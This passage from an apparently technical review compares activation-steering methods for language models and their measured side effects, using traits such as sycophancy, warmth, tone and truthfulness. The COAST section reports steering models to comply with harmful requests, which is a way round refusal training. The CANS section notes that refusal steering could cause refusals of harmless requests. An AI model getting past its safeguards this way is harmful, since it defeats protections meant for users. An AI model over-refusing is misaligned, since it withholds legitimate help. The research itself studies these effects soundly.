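Adding u₁ preserves the second coordinate but changes the dot product with u₂, while the subtraction does the reverse. We can't determine from the mathematics alone which of these quantities, if either, the later layers use to produce the second behaviour, because the theorem applies only to the layer where the steering takes place.

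Ogasawara and colleagues' "parameterized" steering moves each activation to a chosen position along the steering vector, instead of adding the same amount to every activation. If two vectors overlap, setting the second trait shifts the first away from its chosen position. The practical advantage of the new coordinates is that both traits can be set exactly, in either order.

### How much the behaviours still interfere

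To test the method, Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat along pairs of traits and asked it questions with two possible answers. A trait's score is the logit (the model's output before softmax) of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the answer that does not. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the steering strength of the other varies, so complete separation would give zero. Range is how much a trait's score can change as steering along that trait goes from fully negative to fully positive. The table averages ten combinations of closely related traits, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.76.

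| Measure | Ordinary addition | Setting traits in turn | Setting separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.51 | 0.98 or 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Range, other trait steered down | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, other trait steered up | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |

With separate coordinates, sensitivity was 45% lower than with ordinary addition and the range was about twice as large. But most of this improvement came from setting positions rather than from separating the coordinates. Setting overlapping traits one after the other gave a sensitivity of 0.98 for a trait set first and 0.36 for a trait set second. The average of these, 0.67, is lower than the 0.83 for separate coordinates, so the separation mainly removes the dependence on order.

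Traits whose vectors barely overlap also interfered. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of 0.028, so their coordinates are already almost separate. Even so, wealth-seeking had a sensitivity of 0.57 under ordinary addition and 0.22 with separate coordinates. Setting the two traits in turn gave nearly the same sensitivity as separate coordinates, 0.21 to 0.23. The remaining interference must arise after the steered layer.

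The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. In Qwen3 8B, separate coordinates gave an average range of 0.69 when the other trait was steered down, compared with 0.54 for ordinary addition, but 0.38 compared with 0.62 when the other trait was steered up. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers steered towards truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers. Setting separate coordinates raised the share of truthful answers from 63% to 78.5%, but setting positions without separating them raised it to 84% and also did slightly better on the other two traits.

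Ogasawara and colleagues' leading example, an attempt to make a model warmer but less sycophantic, shows how much a model's behaviour can differ from the coordinates. The numbers are the percentages of questions on which the model preferred the answer showing each trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy, ordinary addition | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
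| Less sycophancy and more warmth, separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Using separate coordinates left the model 13 points warmer than ordinary addition did, at the same level of sycophancy. But the model was still 18.5 points less warm than before steering, even though half of the intervention was meant to make it warmer. Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate interference, and suspect that some of their examples of one trait also contain the other.

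A version that adds a fixed amount to each coordinate scored 42.0 for warmth, while ordinary addition scored 30.0. By the formula above, the two methods should be identical at the same strengths, so the difference must come from the strengths or the implementation, not from the change of coordinates.

### ORBIT

Another way to reduce interference is to combine the traits before steering. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, published in June, describe each trait by two directions: its difference in means and the main direction in which the paired differences vary. For K traits, these span a subspace of at most 2K dimensions. ORBIT splits an activation into the part inside this subspace and the part orthogonal to it,

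h = h_in + h_⊥

and replaces it with

h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_⊥

where t is a vector of length one. ORBIT builds t from the difference-in-means vectors of the traits that the current activation opposes, giving more weight to those it opposes more strongly. If the activation opposes none of them, ORBIT leaves it alone. This rotation keeps the activation's length the same. An optional boost then adds a further push within the subspace, which can change the length.

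The part of the activation outside the subspace stays exactly the same at the point of intervention. Ordinary steering has a similar guarantee, since adding a vector changes nothing orthogonal to it. In both cases, later layers can carry the change into other directions. ORBIT also intervenes twice in every layer, so every intervention after the first acts on activations that earlier ones have already affected.

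Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with adding the steering vectors together. They used one set of five conversational tones, such as "concise" and "expert", and one set of five personality traits, such as empathy and deception. GPT-4o mini rated each steered trait from 0 to 10 and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. The table averages the results for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with coherence after the slash.

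| Traits steered at once | Unsteered | Added vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.9 / 90 | 6.1 / 87 | 6.4 / 88 |
| 2 tones | 5.0 / 91 | 5.8 / 86 | 6.2 / 88 |
| 3 tones | 5.2 / 91 | 5.6 / 86 | 5.7 / 87 |
| 1 personality trait | 1.4 / 94 | 2.6 / 87 | 3.5 / 90 |
| 2 personality traits | 1.7 / 93 | 2.2 / 87 | 3.6 / 89 |
| 3 personality traits | 1.9 / 93 | 2.1 / 87 | 3.6 / 89 |

ORBIT's advantage is clear for personality traits, where added vectors had almost no effect once there were three. For tones, its gain over the unsteered model shrank from 2.5 points with one tone to 0.5 with three, and its lead over added vectors almost disappeared. Some tones conflict in their meaning as well as their geometry. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45 in Llama-3.2-3B, and a short answer has limited room for technical detail. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered three tones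 at once in the same model, the tone that gained least was slightly weaker on average than without steering.

General ability changed little. On short versions of six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B stayed within 3 points of its unsteered accuracy on most tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. But coherence fell by 2 to 4 points on average, and the six benchmarks cover few of the behaviours that Ong and colleagues found to shift under steering. ORBIT can raise a named trait or, with the sign reversed, suppress it, but it has no setting that holds a trait's expression in the text constant while others change.

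## Penalising side effects instead of forbidding them

A projection either removes a direction completely or leaves it alone. But some directions disturb the output a hundred or a million times more than others, and there is no clear boundary between the harmless ones and the rest. We can avoid choosing a boundary by penalising movement along each direction according to how much it disturbs the output, then finding the step that produces the intended change with the smallest total penalty.

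### The cheapest step

Let g be the gradient of the target behaviour, so that a small change δ in the activation changes the behaviour by about gᵀδ, the dot product of the two. Let G be a matrix for which ½δᵀGδ measures the side effects of δ. It could be the output metric, but several methods use something else. To change the behaviour by an amount c, we minimise

½δᵀGδ subject to gᵀδ = c

At the minimum, no small move that keeps gᵀδ constant can reduce the cost. The gradient of the cost, Gδ, must therefore be a multiple of g. If G is invertible, δ is then a multiple of G⁻¹g, and the condition gᵀδ = c fixes which one:

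δ = cG⁻¹g / (gᵀG⁻¹g)

The cost of this step is

c² / (2gᵀG⁻¹g)

When G is the identity matrix, all directions are penalised equally and the step is along g. Otherwise, G⁻¹ shrinks the components of g along heavily penalised directions without removing them. A hard constraint is the limit in which the penalty is infinite for the protected directions and equal for all others. G⁻¹ then becomes the projection P, and the step becomes cPg/(gᵀPg), which is the projected gradient scaled up to produce the full change.

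At the other extreme, the penalty may be zero along some directions. G then has no inverse, but we can add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible. As that multiple approaches zero, the step moves entirely into these directions, provided g has a component in them. Penalising side effects therefore gives the null-space solution when there is one. This can't happen if G is the output metric in the same context as the target behaviour, because moving along a null direction can't steer the model in that context. It can happen if G comes from protected prompts and g from others.

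### Two examples

In this example, G = diag(100, 1), so a step along the first axis is penalised 100 times as much as an equally long step along the second, and the requested change is c = 1. The table compares a plain step along g, a step under a hard constraint that forbids movement along the first axis, and the weighted step from the formula.

| Gradient g | | Plain | Hard constraint | Weighted |
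|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Step | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| | Cost | 12.6 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| (1, 0.05) | Step | (0.998, 0.05) | (0, 20) | (0.8, 4) |
| | Cost | 49.8 | 200 | 40 |

In the first example, both axes affect the behaviour equally, so avoiding the heavily penalised one loses almost nothing. The hard constraint gives a step whose penalty is 1% higher than that of the best possible step and 1/25 that of the plain step.

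In the second case, the low-penalty axis has only a twentieth of the high-penalty axis's effect. The hard constraint therefore requires a step of 20 units along the low-penalty axis. The penalty for this step is five times that of the weighted step and four times that of a step with no protection. The quadratic penalty also assumes a small step. A step of length 20 is probably too large for the approximation to hold, so the actual side effects could be very different.

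Each axis contributes gᵢ²/Gᵢ to gᵀG⁻¹g, its squared effect divided by its penalty. A hard constraint discards the contributions of the protected axes, which are 0.01 out of 1.01 in the first example and 0.01 out of 0.0125 in the second. A projection therefore works well if directions with low penalties can produce most of the steering effect. Key-invariant projection may have removed most of the effect of query steering because the behaviour depends mainly on sensitive directions.

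Wang and colleagues prove that if a step produces the right change c but differs from the step with the smallest penalty by e, its penalty is exactly ½eᵀGe larger. In the second example, the plain step differs from the weighted one by about (0.2, −3.95). Most of this large difference lies along the lightly penalised axis, so it adds only 9.8 to the penalty. Two steering vectors can therefore point in very different directions and have similar side effects.

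### FishBack: the output metric as the price

Wang and colleagues built FishBack on this calculation. Its G is the output metric for the context being steered, carried back to the steered layer through the Jacobian. This G measures both the intended change and the side effects. Under an assumption about how the target tokens' probabilities are related, the intended change is the same size for every step that reaches the target, so the step with the smallest total change, as measured by G, also has the smallest side effects.

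They tested it on verb endings. When the model was about to write "run", for example, they steered it towards "runs", "running" or "ran" until the new form had 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. They then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The comparison is fair because every method has to achieve the same change in the target. The table shows how many times larger the divergence was with other methods than with FishBack, as a median over cases.

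| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Plain step along the gradient | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods, picked case by case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The two methods in the second row differ only in the weighting, so the row isolates its effect. Results varied a lot between cases, and the difference-in-means vector did better than FishBack in about 30% of them.

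For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through these models, the advantage mostly disappeared, and only 3 of 36 comparisons remained statistically significant. Wang and colleagues point out that side effects differ less between directions at that depth, so avoiding the directions with the largest side effects helps less.

The problem in the second example also came up in practice. The pure formula sometimes required impractically long steps, because the direction it chose had so little effect on the target. FishBack therefore fixes the cosine between its step and the gradient, at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and uses the formula only to choose the rest of the direction. It takes 30 steps and recalculates after each one. Even so, it reached only 68 to 75% of the targets in Qwen3-8B, compared with 23 to 36%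 for the plain gradient. The table includes only cases in which both methods succeeded.

The test also covers a narrow kind of preservation. In every context, the model's three most probable tokens were verb forms that together held at least 70% of the probability, so the test measured side effects only on the remaining 30% or less, at a single token. FishBack computes a new step for each context and has no protected set, so nothing in the method preserves behaviour on other prompts. None of the methods compared imposed a null-space constraint.

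### COAST: activations as the price

The output metric is expensive to compute. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use a price that needs no Jacobian. Their method, COAST, replaces an activation h with a new activation x and minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of the products h_ref h_refᵀ over a sample of reference activations. Written out, the cost is the average of ((x − h)·h_ref)², so it penalises movement along directions in which ordinary activations are large. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same kind of matrix that AlphaSteer uses to find its null space. AlphaSteer uses it to decide which activations to respond to, whereas COAST uses it to decide which way to push.

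COAST also keeps the activation's length constant and requires the new activation to have a chosen cosine with the steering vector. The fixed length rules out a simple closed formula, so COAST uses gradient descent on a sphere to search for the point with the lowest penalty. If Σ is the identity, the result is the same as that of Slerp, an existing method that rotates the activation towards the steering vector by the shortest route.

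Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured their accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal rates of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20 points more accurate than models steered with an ordinary added vector. But the comparison with Slerp, which also preserves length but has no weighting, suggests that COAST's weighting contributed little. The figures are averages over the full range of steering strengths, in percent.

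| Model | Compliance: Slerp | Compliance: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp did better to gradient descent steps that were too large. Another possible reason is that Σ is a poor guide to which directions most affect the output. Azizi and colleagues found, at least in one model and layer, that the directions in which activations vary most were almost unrelated to those to which the output was most sensitive.

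As evidence for Σ, Nguyen and colleagues report that the penalty's correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. However, the points came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering raises the penalty and lowers accuracy whatever Σ is, so the plain distance between x and h might correlate with accuracy just as well.

They mention AlphaSteer's approach, which they consider complementary to their own, but did not test COAST against it.

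### CANS: a budget for disturbing ordinary text

FishBack penalises changes to the output in the context it steers. Protecting other prompts requires a penalty measured on those prompts, which *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides. CANS multiplies the activation of each feed-forward neuron (each entry of what AlphaEdit calls a key) by its own factor, rather than adding a vector. A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged.

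To find the gradient g, they mark the words in sample answers that express the target behaviour, such as "unethical" in a refusal, and calculate how scaling each neuron would change the probability of those words. For the price, they take passages from Wikipedia, let the unmodified model continue them, and estimate how much scaling each neuron would change the distribution of continuations. They then turn the problem around and look for the largest effect within a fixed budget ε:

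maximise gᵀδ subject to ½δᵀFδ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of changes to the factors and F is the matrix of penalty weights. The solution is again a multiple of F⁻¹g, this time scaled to use the whole budget.

The full matrix is too large to store because a model has so many neurons, so Wu and colleagues keep only its diagonal. The diagonal ignores how the effects of different neurons combine. If two neurons affect the output in the same way and change by the same amount, the full matrix would give twice the penalty that the diagonal does. Wu and colleagues also add the median penalty coefficient to every neuron's coefficient, so changing a neuron is penalised even if it has no measurable effect on the Wikipedia continuations. An exact null-space method would let such neurons change without limit.

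The table gives the rate of unwanted answers followed by the average score on three tests of general capability, both in percent. "Gradient only" selects neurons by g and scales them by the same factor, without considering side effects. Each method's results come from the setting that gave the fewest unwanted answers.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
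| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |

CANS kept more capability than the gradient-only version in all six cases, with about the same control or better. Its largest capability loss was 3.6 points, for Llama-3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, raising the budget about eightyfold cut harmful answers from 10% to 1.75% and lowered capability by a further 0.7 points.

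These are among the best results for any method in this area, but the capability tests (MMLU, a set of reasoning problems and a test of following instructions) would miss some likely side effects. They include no harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the model might refuse because the refusal steering makes words of refusal more likely on every prompt. The sample answers for truthfulness include "I don't know", so Llama-3.1-8B may have become more truthful partly by declining to answer. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared their method with a null-space constraint.

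### Steering several values at once

The formula can also handle more than one condition. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) wanted to emphasise one value in answers about climate change without affecting the others. The four values are accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations.

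Let the columns of D be the steering vectors for these values, each of length one, and let C = DᵀD be the matrix of their cosines. If w lists how much emphasis to put on each value, Pan and colleagues add the vector

DC⁻¹w

The dot product of DC⁻¹w with each steering vector is exactly the requested amount, because DᵀDC⁻¹w = w. It is also the shortest such vector, so it solves the minimisation above with G equal to the identity and one condition for each value.

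This is a hard constraint, although it resembles a soft penalty. When w targets a single value, the dot products with all the other vectors must be zero. The result is the steering vector with its projection onto the subspace spanned by the others subtracted, as in the previous section, and then scaled up to restore the full dot product. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for social justice and future generations have a cosine of 0.87, so the corrected vector for either must be at least twice as long as the original.

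A language model compared steered and unsteered answers to 200 questions and judged which put more emphasis on each value. A win rate of 50% means no change on average. With the usual sum of vectors, the steered answer won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the other values. With the correction, it won 56.8% on the target and 42.9% on the others. Pan and colleagues subtract the win rate on the other values from the win rate on the target, and report that this net effect rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points.

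Most of this gain comes from suppressing the other values. If the aim is to leave them unchanged, 49.4% is better than 42.9%. The earlier linear formula for side effects predicts this kind of overshoot whenever the original side effect was smaller than the overlap between the vectors implies. But the 49.4% is an average, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

The net effect also rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B with the same type of vector, and it rose by 4.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Instructing Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise the target value, without steering, gave 16.9 points, and combining the instruction with corrected steering gave 27.7.

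Pan and colleagues also tried softening the constraint by replacing C⁻¹ with (C + εI)⁻¹. They compared the hard and softened versions in Llama-3.1-8B on just 20 questions and two target values. At a steering strength of 20, the net effect was 12.5 points with the hard version, and 5.0, −0.4 and −5.0 with ε at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At a strength of 25, it was 6.7 points with ε = 0.1 and 0 with the hard version. At 30, it was 7.5 with ε = 0.5 and −7.9 with the hard version. They conclude from this test that the exact inverse is best, but differences of this size between neighbouring settings are within the noise.

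A version that used the output metric did not work. It produced coefficients in the millions, and when they scaled these down to a usable size, the vector raised all four values about equally. They estimate that the linear approximation is accurate only for pushes below 1% of the activation's length, whereas steering takes about 15%.

FishBack relies on the same approximation and worked, perhaps because it takes many small steps and recalculates as it goes. Wang and colleagues also found, in a small artificial model, that the formula's direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true optimum, even for steps far too large for its estimate of the damage to be reliable. A more important difference may be in g, because a weighted step needs a good estimate of what steers the behaviour as well as of what does damage. The probability of a verb form has an exact gradient, but Pan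 and colleagues had to estimate the effect on each value from a judge's scores, and these estimates varied between questions by almost 12 times their average.

### Comparing methods at an equal change in output

These papers set the steering strength in different ways. Wang and colleagues compared steps with the same effect on the target, Wu and colleagues used each method at its most effective setting, and Pan and colleagues set the size of the push to a fixed fraction of the activation's length.

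Comparing steps of equal length can be badly misleading. In the first two-dimensional example, a plain step of length 1 changes the behaviour by 1.41 and has a side-effect penalty of 25. A step of length 1 along the low-penalty axis changes the behaviour by 1 and has a penalty of 0.5. If we shorten the plain step until its penalty is also 0.5, it changes the behaviour by only 0.2.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match steering vectors by how much they change the output on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the target behaviour. Let F be the output metric averaged over these prompts. If the strength is such that steering along v causes a KL divergence of κ, the behaviour changes by about

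√(2κ) × (g·v) / √(vᵀFv)

The length of v cancels out, leaving a measure of how much intended effect the vector produces relative to the disturbance it causes. The vector that maximises this measure is F⁻¹g, which is the weighted step again.

This kind of matching would not work for a perfect null-space method, because the method would cause no change on neutral prompts and so could not reach the chosen divergence at any strength. To compare such a method with the others, we would have to fix the effect on the target and measure the divergence on neutral prompts. Neither SteerCheck nor the papers on the other four methods do this with a null-space method.

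Luo and colleagues applied their matching to a difference-in-means vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They compared it with 960 other vectors: 320 random ones, 320 from the subspace in which activations vary most, and 320 built from the same examples with the labels randomly swapped. They adjusted the strength of each vector until the average divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, without looking at the vector's effect on sycophancy. The table groups the vectors by their cosine similarity to the original vector.

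| Average cosine with the original vector | Effect, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector can therefore point in quite a different direction from the original and keep most of its effect, without disturbing neutral text any more than the original does. This is encouraging for constrained steering. Going by this table, even the earlier projection that left a cosine of only 0.44 with the original vector might keep about 80% of the control. That is a rough guess, because the table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and a projection removes particular directions rather than random ones.

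The purely random vectors, whose cosines were all close to zero, had 26.5% of the original's effect on average. The linear formula puts their average effect close to zero, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. About a quarter of the original's apparent effect may therefore have come from disturbing the model at all, even at a tenth of a nat.

A small change on neutral prompts is also weak evidence that steering will have little effect on prompts that resemble the target. Luo and colleagues tested sycophancy steering in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored each model's answers in two ways, giving four results. In all four, steering made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong. In three, it also made the correct answer less likely when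 the user was right, so part of the vector's effect was to make the model disagree with the user.
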